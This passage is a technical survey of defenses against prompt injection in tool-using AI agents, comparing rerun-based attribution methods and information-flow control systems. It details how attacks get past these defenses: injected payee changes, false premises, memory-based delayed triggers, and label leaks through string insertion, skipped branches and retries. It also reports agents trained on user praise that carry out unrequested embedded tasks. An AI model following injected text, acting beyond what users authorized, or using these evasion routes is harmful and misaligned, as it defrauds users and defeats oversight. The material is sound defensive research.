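The survival test first checks whether the second run called the same function. If it did so with the same arguments, the original call runs. If the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task, given the alternatives from the second run. In the payment example, both runs might call the payment function, the original for Mallory and the second for Alice, and the judge should reject the payment to Mallory. AttriGuard then returns an empty result to the agent, with a warning to continue with the user's task.

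He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four static attacks, whose wording is fixed in advance. They excluded 62 of the 944 test cases because the attacker's goal was only to change the agent's text or because the user had delegated the decision to the untrusted content. The attack success rate on the remaining 882 was 0%, although attacks optimized against AttriGuard sometimes succeed. Without an attack, AttriGuard reduced utility by about 3%.

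With the defense, the agent's model used about twice as many tokens, not counting those used by the models that rewrite and judge. Total running time roughly tripled.

In an ablation with GPT-4.1 mini, the lightest level of rewriting let 12.2% of attacks through, while the other two levels let none through. Running the agent only on rewritten text also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 61.8% of attack-free tasks, compared with 70.6% under the full defense. Rewriting can lose details that a tool call needs, so it is better to use the rewritten text only for the test and let the agent carry out the task with the original.

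Utility loss is larger on long tasks than the average suggests. Llama 3.3 70B's utility fell by roughly 20% on the travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. Each harmless call is tested separately, so the chance that at least one fails grows with the number of calls. If each call passes independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all 18 pass is about 83%.

### Replacing the user's request

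*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defense, instead keeps the tool results and replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarize the content and execute any instructions in it. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably didn't depend on the user's request. Without the request to pay Alice, her account number gives the agent no reason to pay anyone, but the line about Mallory still does. MELON therefore tests whether the untrusted text is sufficient for the action, whereas deletion tests whether it is necessary.

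MELON, a defense by Zhu and colleagues, reduced the average attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.2%. It raised false alarms on nine tasks (9.3%), and in all of them the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Of 66 attacks that got past MELON, 73% achieved their goal through the agent's text, which MELON doesn't check.

MELON should also miss attacks that need the user's request to work. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two packages that the user has already authorized. The attacker supplies a false premise that changes which one meets the user's criterion. When MELON removes the request, it also removes the criterion, so the agent no longer makes the harmful choice and MELON treats the original choice as legitimate. The same should happen in the payment example if the file only presents Mallory's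 account number as Alice's new one.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change. Each time a tool returns content, it saves the agent's state and compares the next action under up to four conditions, which pair either the user's request or a fixed audit prompt with either the original content or a cleaned copy. The audit prompt is an instruction to quote any text meant to direct the agent, and the cleaned copy omits only those passages. In the payment example, cleaning would ideally remove the line about Mallory and keep Alice's account number, which would make the comparison close to the one we want.

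| Defense | What stays fixed | What changes | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | The proposed action and the rest of the context | The user's request or one tool result is deleted | The action depends more on a tool result than on the request |
| AttriGuard | The user's request and past actions | All tool results are weakened | The call disappears |
| MELON | The tool results | The user's request becomes a neutral one | The call remains |
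| AgentSentry | The saved state around the request and the new content | The request, the new content, or both | Mainly, the call disappears when the content is cleaned |

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 949 AgentDojo cases with each of three models and recorded no successful attacks. For each model, this result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 0.39% on such cases. AgentSentry can still miss false facts, because they contain no command to remove. In a smaller test of 19 working attacks designed against it, two succeeded, and both presented the attacker's address as ordinary recipient data.

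They also reran the other defenses on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, and got worse results than the original developers had reported. AttriGuard's average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.5% to 7.3%, and it intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. CausalArmor's ASR was 12.0% to 13.0%, and it intervened in 45% to 66%. Developers may not tune rival defenses as well as their own, and the models differed from those in the original tests. Still, two of the three kinds of attack were also in AttriGuard's own evaluation, so I wouldn't assume the method always achieves the 0% reported there.

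### Copies and combinations

Deleting one file at a time misses an attack when the line about Mallory is in two files, because the remaining copy still works. It also misleads when two passages work only together, as when one file describes Mallory as Alice's accountant and another asks that Alice's payments go to her accountant. The table compares the two situations, using invented probabilities that the agent pays Mallory.

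| Files in the context | Two copies of the line | Two halves of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Only the first | 100% | 0% |
| Only the second | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

When the payment requires both halves of the text, deleting either one stops it, so each half appears fully responsible and their effects add up to 200 percentage points. Rerunning the agent with only one half at a time would lead to the opposite error, because neither half would trigger the payment and both would appear irrelevant.

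*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often copies mislead in a different setting, with models answering questions from images of document pages. When a fact appeared more than once, 76% to 94% of correct answers survived the masking of one instance. For 41% to 56% of these questions, masking one instance left the answer unchanged but masking every instance changed it, so the first result wrongly suggested that the masked instance was unnecessary. When *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave each agent in a team an identical clone, leave-one-out scores collapsed because the clone could always do the missing agent's work.

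Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an injection over several passages. They argue that this is hard to do in natural language, because an attack usually needs one decisive passage that turns the earlier context into an immediate command. This is a reasonable answer for an attack split into parts, but it doesn't address an attack that repeats the whole instruction. Their defense treats each tool result as one unit, so it would delete two copies in the same file together. It would not delete both together if the attacker pasted the same line into two emails that the agent opens separately.

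*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding which steps caused an agent's failure, uses Shapley values to divide responsibility. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the action's probability when that passage is added to the context, taken over every possible order of adding the passages. With two copies, the first one added raises the probability by 100 points and the second by nothing. With two halves, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100 points. Each passage averages 50 points in both cases, so although the values always add up to the total effect, here they can't distinguish copies from halves. To tell which it was, an investigator has to look at the individual runs.

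The number of reruns also grows quickly, because 20 tool results have more than a million possible subsets. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore samples random orders instead of testing every subset. A defense that only needs to decide whether to block a call can use fewer reruns by weakening all the untrusted text at once, as AttriGuard does. This should catch instructions that are duplicated or split across files, though it doesn't show which file to clean.

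### Influence that outlasts the text

An injection can also affect the agent's later steps through what the agent has written. Suppose the agent reads the file at step 3, notes that Mallory now handles Alice's payments, and sends the money at step 5. If an experimenter deletes the file just before step 5 but leaves the note, the agent may still pay Mallory. This test measures only the file's direct effect at step 5. To measure the total effect, the experimenter would have to remove the injected line before step 3 and rerun everything that follows.

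Total effects are harder to measure. As *Causal Agent Replay* points out, rerunning an early step also resamples every random step after it, so the action can change for reasons unrelated to the edit. The experimenter therefore needs many runs with and without the line, and each run takes longer than rerunning a single step.

The defenses mostly measure direct effects. CausalArmor removes the agent's earlier reasoning only after flagging a tool result, so the note about Mallory would still be there during the test. AttriGuard copies past actions exactly, including any reasoning the agent wrote with them. This makes the two runs comparable, but it also carries the note into the run meant to be free of the injection's control. MELON drops past actions from its second run, which avoids this problem.

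Persistent memory makes it harder to trace an action to its source. If the agent saved the note last week, the original file may no longer be in the context. Rerunning the agent without the memory entry can show that the entry influenced the payment, but tracing the entry back to the file requires a record of where it came from.

Zhang and colleagues built a set of 96 attacks that use delayed triggers, persistent memory or fragments spread over a long run. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Against MELON, 32 succeeded, but MELON also blocked messages that users had asked for and completed none of the tasks. AgentSentry's developers designed the test that produced this ranking, but AttriGuard's many failures are consistent with influence passing through the copied history.

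In half of these attacks, the agent sent the user's requested message to the right person, but the injection had led it to collect extra material for the message in earlier steps. AgentSentry looks for such cases by tracking its comparisons over three consecutive tool results. When Zhang and colleagues turned this tracking off, successful attacks of this kind rose from 7 to 43 out of 48.

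## Does influence from outside content show that an action was unauthorized?

The agent can't pay Alice without the file that holds her account number, but the file has no authority over who gets the money. An action can also be unauthorized even if no outside text led the agent to take it, as when the agent misreads the request and pays Alice twice.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats an injection as a confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission tricks a program that has permission into acting for them. Mallory initiates the payment, but the agent makes it using the user's authority. A defense therefore needs to limit what the agent may do as well as track what influenced it.

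The defenses that rerun or rescore an agent's action mostly measure whether outside content influenced it. Ordinary tests can't show whether this is enough to identify unauthorized actions, because an attack usually changes the outside text, the action and its authorization all at once.

### Moving the account number

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases that separate these changes, six each for sending money, sending an email, adding a person to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. In one version of a case, the user's request contains a value the action needs, such as Alice's account number. In another, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The action, its effect and the user's permission stay the same. For comparison, they also included an unauthorized action that uses the same function, such as a payment to Mallory.

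Two models scored the actions using CausalArmor's leave-one-out measure. The score is the request's support for the action minus the tool's support, so a lower score looks more like an attack.

| Average change in the score | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action is unauthorized instead of authorized | −0.53 | −0.46 |

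Moving the value to the tool made the authorized action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both models. For Llama, the request's support fell by 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75, which accounts for the 1.18 drop in the score. Real violations also changed the score, but on average by less than this harmless change did. The harmless change had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases for Llama and in 14 for Gemma.

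The direction of this result probably generalizes better than its size, because a long account number should shift the score more than a first name would.

Ordinary tasks also provide some evidence. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 sensitive actions in harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request was the main support for the action in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to look it up. With so few actions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 16 to 94 percentage points. The 16.7% figure conflicts with Kim and colleagues' expectation that the user's request will be the main support for a harmless action.

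### From scores to blocked actions

No threshold on this score separated authorized from unauthorized actions well. CausalArmor's default threshold, applied to the Llama scores, flagged 62.5% of authorized actions and 75.0% of unauthorized ones. Thresholds that flagged no authorized actions caught only 25.0% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

Ahad and colleagues had no released code for CausalArmor, so they produced these figures by rebuilding the score from the published formulas. When they ran their version as a complete defense, 3.4% of attacks succeeded. Kim and colleagues reported an average of 0.29% for the original, but on different models and attacks. The original score might therefore behave somewhat differently at a given threshold.

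AgentWatcher, a monitor that checks influential text against written rules, did better when the outside text agreed with the user. It flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged every action, authorized or not. Flagging all of these actions is reasonable for an injection detector, but it would also stop the payment to Alice.

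AttriGuard checks whether an agent still makes a tool call when the outside text is made to sound less like a command. In 240 trials of each type, it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones. The test therefore found no sign that AttriGuard blocks unauthorized actions more often. It doesn't establish the reverse either, because the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

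This is because AttriGuard automatically approves a call if the second run produces an identical one, which happened for 57.5% of unauthorized calls but only 29.2% of authorized ones. Nearly all the other calls went to AttriGuard's judge, which blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it received and 66% of the authorized ones. The judge could therefore distinguish between them to some extent, but most unauthorized calls never reached it.

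In these tests the experimenters fixed the proposed action in advance, whereas a working agent chooses its own and can try again after a block. Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard live on 14 tasks. With conflicting text present, the unauthorized outcome fell from 24.3% of runs without the defense to 2.9% with it. The authorized outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, which could be due to chance. AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action 13 times, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It blocked an authorized action nine times, and the user didn't get the authorized result in any of those cases. The conflicting text was a single fixed instruction, so the live test doesn't show how well the defense would work against an attacker who adapts.

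### How the guardrails' developers could reply

Kim and colleagues could reply that a flag from CausalArmor only sends the tool result to the sanitizer and doesn't block the action. If the sanitizer keeps the facts, a false alarm about Alice's account number only delays the payment. In the reconstruction, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered the sanitizer, which took about 2.4 seconds on average. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that those tasks failed.

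He and colleagues reply instead that AttriGuard separates information from control and was never meant to penalize influence itself. The rewritten file still contains Alice's number, so the second run should still pay her. By their definition, outside text drives a call only if it has more influence than the user's task warrants.

This handles the account number in principle. But deciding what a task "warrants" is itself a judgment about authorization, which comparing two runs can't provide. In AttriGuard, that judgment comes mainly from the judge, which doesn't check calls that are the same in both runs.

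### "Do the tasks in this file"

Information is easiest to distinguish from control when the user names the action and the file fills in a detail. The distinction gets harder to make as the user delegates more. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file determines the payee and the amount, and if the user asks it to do the tasks in a file, the file determines the actions as well. He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets outside text fully determine the action or argument that the attacker wants.

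Someone deploying AttriGuard can't tell from the user's request alone whether the exclusion applies, because that also depends on the attack. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a stranger has changed the account number in it. The bill then determines only what the user let it determine, so the attack seems to fall outside the defense's scope. If the stranger instead adds a command to change the user's password, the attack is in scope, even though the request is the same.

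Attacks optimized against AttriGuard exploited a similar ambiguity. They succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 on Llama 3.3 70B, and every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more detailed information was available there. This left no command for AttriGuard to weaken, and looking up more information is a plausible part of many tasks. He et al. argue that the attribution isn't wrong in such cases, because the user's task may authorize the visit. If so, correctly identifying what influenced an action doesn't show whether the action was safe.

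Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a shared to-do list, to which a colleague has added a line about paying Alice and a stranger has added one about paying Mallory. Both lines arrive in the same tool result, have the same kind of influence on the agent and fit the request equally well. They differ in who wrote them and in whether the user meant to accept tasks from that person, and the text may not reveal either. He et al. acknowledge that causal attribution can't verify that content is authentic when the user has delegated a decision to it.

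*AgentTracer* (2026) checks each tool call directly against a scope of authorized actions built from the user's request. Outside content can fill gaps in that scope only if the user explicitly allows that source to. This check would stop the agent from following a stray command in a file the user only wanted summarized. It would probably not stop the payment to Mallory if the user had named the to-do list as a source of tasks.

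Excluding delegation matters more the more often it occurs, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that common benchmarks understate how often agents need outside instructions. Its 60 tasks each depend on at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defense, 10% with PIGuard, a classifier that filters out suspected injections, and none with a similar classifier from ProtectAI. The evaluation didn't include CausalArmor or AttriGuard, so it is unknown how much they would interfere with such tasks.

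### The same text under different requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reversed the design of Ahad and colleagues. They kept the outside text the same and changed what the user authorized. In one example, an email about a contract mentions that an automated reply confirming receipt is fine. The user asks either for a summary of pending emails or for replies that confirm receipt, and a reply is appropriate only in the second case. On such emails, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 97% of the time when the user asked for one and 50% of the time when the user didn't.

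They also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can always make a claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as that a department head has approved a refund. A policy that rejected all such claims would also block actions justified by true ones. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim, so an agent that could ask the department head would avoid the dilemma in that case.

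Some models are much better at distinguishing tasks the user delegated from tasks the user didn't. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, gave agents the same content with and without a clause in the user's request telling them to "complete the task described in it". Qwen3.8-27B did the task in 98.5% of runs with the clause and 1.5% without it.

That distinction weakened when the agent learned from its users. Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations in which the user always asked for the embedded task and praised the agent for completing it. The agent then did the task in 23.0% of runs without the clause. It had been rewarded for the action but had no evidence from the praise that permission mattered. When the agent instead learned by storing written skills, attacks on new content succeeded 35.8% of the time. Adding conversations that praised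 the agent for leaving unrequested tasks alone lowered this to 5.8%.

### Would a measure of source role do better?

No study has tested internal measures of source role on matched cases like these, so what follows is inference from what each one measures.

Ye and colleagues' role probes would probably avoid the error with the account number. They measure userness, which is how much a passage looks to the model like the user's own words, not how much the action depends on the passage. A bare account number in a file shouldn't look much like a user speaking, even if the agent can't make the payment without it.

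Delegation is harder for these probes. The agent should follow some of the text in the to-do list, but a perfect probe would attribute both the lines about Alice and those about Mallory to a tool. An imperfect probe might flag both, because items on a to-do list are worded like a user's requests.

The instruction-or-data direction Yu and colleagues studied may be closer to authorization. Their prompts differ in whether the user wants a command executed or summarized, which resembles the difference Wang and colleagues tested. The direction might therefore represent that the user has delegated something to the file. But it would presumably mark both Alice's and Mallory's lines as instructions, and editing along it had little effect on attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment.

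Signals that measure influence more directly should have the same problem fully. Attention Tracker raises an alarm when attention moves from the user's instruction to the data, which could also happen when the instruction is to follow the data. Activation patching would have the same difficulty, because replacing the hidden states of the to-do list with those of an empty list should stop both the payment to Alice and the one to Mallory.

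A model's hidden states could contain information about authorization that none of these methods uses. The user's request usually comes before the file, so the states of the file's tokens can reflect what the user asked the agent to do with it. The behavior of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that the model represents this somewhere. One could train a probe on pairs like those of Wang and colleagues, which combine the same file with different requests, and then test it on the 24 cases. Such a probe might detect whether the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in the file. It would still need a reliable record of who wrote each line to distinguish the colleague's task from the stranger's.

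## How does information-flow control limit untrusted content without looking inside the model?

Information-flow control (IFC) uses software around the model to label each piece of data by its source, update the labels as the agent works, and check them before every tool call. It doesn't try to determine what the model did with untrusted text. If the labels and policies are right, an injection can't get past the check however the attacker words it, a guarantee that probes and reruns don't offer. The main drawback is that IFC also blocks legitimate work. For example, Alice's account number comes from the same untrusted file as the line about Mallory, so it gets the same label.

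### Labels and how they combine

IFC is much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model puts labels in an order that determines where data may go. Data with label A may flow to a place with label B only if the order allows it, which is written A ⊑ B.

The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may not enter a place reserved for trusted data. For confidentiality, they are L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H, so secret data may not enter a public place.

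When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. If an agent combines the user's bank balance (trusted and secret) with a web page (untrusted and public), the result is untrusted and secret:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

Confidentiality labels can also list the people allowed to read something, and their join is then the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant may not send it to Marco without asking. Integrity labels can list everyone who may have written something, and their join is then the union of the lists.

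### Noninterference and its exceptions

The strongest guarantee in IFC is noninterference. For integrity, it means that untrusted data can't affect trusted actions at all. For any two inputs x and x′:

if x and x′ contain the same trusted data, then trusted actions(x) = trusted actions(x′)

For a model that samples its output, noninterference requires that any two inputs differing only in the untrusted file give the same probabilities of each action. Rerunning the agent with an altered file tests whether that particular change affects the payment, whereas noninterference rules out an effect from any change. Noninterference would prevent the file from ever causing a payment to Mallory, but it would also prevent the agent from using the file to look up Alice's number.

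Practical systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, for example after the user has confirmed an account number. Declassification treats secret data as public, for example when the user decides to publish a report.

An attacker will try to trigger these exceptions, so a rule called robust declassification lets only a trusted context trigger a release. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the user decides whether to post it.

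Some release decisions depend on meaning, because a message can reveal a secret without quoting it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) assigns these decisions to a separate model call that is given only the protected records and the proposed output. Software outside the agent triggers the check, so the agent can't skip it. In the paper's tests, 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. The remaining risk is that the separate model misjudges a release.

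### Why one file taints everything that follows

Labels are easy to track in an ordinary program. If a line of code adds a price and a tax, the total depends on those two values and nothing else. In a language model, attention lets each new token draw on every earlier one, and software outside the model can't see which ones mattered. A sound tracker, meaning one that never misses a dependence, must assume that all of them did. For a context with n messages:

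label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

Security researchers call the untrusted label a taint. The table shows how it spreads in the payment example, under a policy that allows payments only from a trusted context. The user has also asked the agent to pay the rent and included the landlord's details in the request.

| Event | Label of the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes both requests | Trusted | The agent may make payments |
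| The agent opens the file | Untrusted | The agent may no longer make payments |
| The agent tries to pay Mallory | Untrusted | Blocked |
| The agent tries to pay Alice | Untrusted | Blocked |
| The agent tries to pay the rent | Untrusted | Blocked |

The policy stops the theft, but it also stops the rent payment, which has nothing to do with the file. A tracker could relax its labels by measuring which text influenced the output, but a wrong measurement would break the guarantee. Another solution is to keep untrusted text out of the context.

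### How FIDES hides untrusted text

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, does this with variables. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a planner that keeps the conversation, a label for the conversation, and a separate memory. It works as follows:

1. The user's message enters the conversation with the label trusted and public, and the planner queries the model.
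2. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. If adding the field would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, the planner stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name.
3. The model can use that name as an argument in a later tool call.
4. Before the call runs, the planner replaces the name with the stored content. The call has the label of the conversation in which the model chose it, while each argument keeps its own label.
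5. A policy check inspects these labels and either allows the call or blocks it. The result of an allowed call gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

The main model often needs information from the hidden text. It can send a question to a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools, and the answer goes into another untrusted variable. The main model can also inspect a variable directly, but this taints the conversation.

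To pay Alice, the main model opens the file and receives only a variable name. It queries the quarantined model for Alice's account number and gets a second variable, which it passes to the payment tool. The decision to pay is trusted because no untrusted text had entered the conversation when the main model made it, but the account number is still untrusted.

A policy that requires every argument to be trusted blocks the payment. A policy that checks only the decision to make the call allows the payment, even though the hidden line may have caused the quarantined model to return Mallory's number. The looser policy therefore stops attacks on control flow but not on data flow. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For a message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body.

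FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Such answers cannot contain an injected command, and a policy may endorse them. For example, the agent can learn whether an email contains a meeting request without exposing the main model to the email.

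One bit can still do harm if it decides whether to pay a bill. An agent could also reconstruct Mallory's ten-digit account number, which contains about 33 bits, by endorsing 34 yes-or-no answers about the file.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's code counted three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers discounted them after examining them by hand. Across all the planners, the discounted cases included blocked calls that the benchmark had counted as successes, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the agent's text.

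This result depends on correct labels. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the test doesn't show whether a company would label its own fields correctly. They also say their policies did not check tool arguments, so the result provides little evidence about attacks that only change the recipient of an expected payment.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

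| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows that task completion falls when taint spreads through the whole context, except in travel, where policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no secrets leak. With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent, although it did worse on travel, where GPT-4o often had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points.

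Some of the remaining failures are model errors. In one Slack task, the agent requested a list of channels it didn't need, which tainted the conversation. Others happen because the policy is working as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocks payments once the agent has read the file.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

The quarantined model comes from an earlier design by the software developer Simon Willison. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

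This leaves the data-flow problem unsolved. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the problem with an example from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its CaMeL system. The user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one.

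CaMeL addresses this by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees only the user's request. For the payment to Alice, the program might be:

```
file = read_file("accounts.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find Alice's account number", file)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=50)
```

The hidden line can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the file. A custom interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. It marks `account` as untrusted because that value came from `file`. Before `send_money` runs, a policy checks this record and can block the payment or ask the user to approve the recipient.

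*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case the developers consider outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the quoted text as a success for the attacker.

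Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with Randori, their own information-flow control agent. The attack figures for CaMeL include only runs that finished.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
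| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

In these banking results, writing the plan first provides nearly all of the security. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan would never include. The policies stop the few remaining attacks, but they cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. That description doesn't match the banking results when the policies are on.

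The benchmark probably understates the value of the policies. Most of its attacks ask for an extra action, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who focuses on making the quarantined model return the wrong account number.

Randori recovers the lost tasks through endorsement. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file, the plan can endorse the payment details before the agent has read them. Without endorsement, tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking endorsement stops this attack but also makes the task impossible.

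### Mistakes in the tracking itself

A guarantee covers only the flows that the software tracks. Garby and colleagues found that when CaMeL's interpreter inserted an untrusted value into a text string, it treated the result as trusted. An attacker's account number could lose its untrusted label this way without anyone deciding to trust it.

They also found leaks of secret data through branches that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program starts with two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both set to true, and then runs three steps:

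1. If the user's balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send an email to the attacker.

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `tmp` remains true and public, so step 2 sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high, although `rich` never gets a secret label, because the interpreter updates labels only when an assignment runs and a skipped assignment can also reveal information.

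A third leak comes from retries. CaMeL tries again after a failed run, and whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret. Each run reveals at most one bit this way, but the retry loop is outside the tracked code, so an attacker could collect the whole secret bit by bit.

Garby and colleagues built Randori in a small programming language, LLMbda, to rule out such mistakes. They gave a computer-checked proof of noninterference for every LLMbda program that uses no endorsement, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Secrets remain protected even if a program endorses untrusted data. The proof still depends on correct labels for the data sources and correct checks in the tools.

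FIDES has a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. Take a fixed sequence of tool calls, and let g(d) be the stored data after the sequence has run on data d. The guarantee is:

if d₁ and d₂ contain the same public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) contain the same public data

This prevents a tool call from copying a secret into a public place, but an observer could still learn something about the secret from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

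### Attacks that a correct system allows

An injection can still change what the agent tells its user. FIDES treats text answers as inconsequential, so its standard policies don't check them. In Costa and colleagues' example, a malicious email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. Tallam and Miller describe a PDF with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent repeats that instruction in its summary, a person might follow it.

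Policies can also be wrong. Someone has to write one for every tool and decide which arguments must be trusted. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, while one that is too strict produces constant requests for approval. Willison points out that users who see too many requests start approving them without thinking.

Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text are the hardest to support. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks are of this kind, compared with 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. If the user asks the agent to do everything in a file, CaMeL's privileged model can't list the steps, because it hasn't read the file. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies off, the model instead wrote a loop that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This let the file control the agent again,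 and an injection succeeded.

Finer labels could help with the shared to-do list from the previous section. If each line is labeled with its author, a policy can accept the colleague's task and reject the stranger's, which it can't do with a single label for the whole file.

### NeuroTaint tracks influence through meaning

Conservative labels show only that data could have influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to find which untrusted sources did influence sensitive actions. It examines the agent's log afterwards, so it can help an investigator trace an attack but can't stop it.

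NeuroTaint builds a graph of how information moved through tool calls and memory. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the note. If the agent makes a payment a week later based on a saved note about Mallory, the graph still connects the payment to the file the note came from.

It then looks for the source's content in the action's arguments, starting with the most precise test:

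1. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source text.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the arguments share.
3. It compares their meanings using sentence embeddings, vectors that are close together for sentences with similar meanings.
4. It repeats the comparison on small chunks of the source, so that a long harmless page doesn't drown out one injected sentence.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This step is meant to catch text that changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action. It resembles the reruns in an earlier section, except that the language model predicts what the agent would do and the agent isn't run again. It tests one source at a time, so it could miss an instruction that appears in two files.

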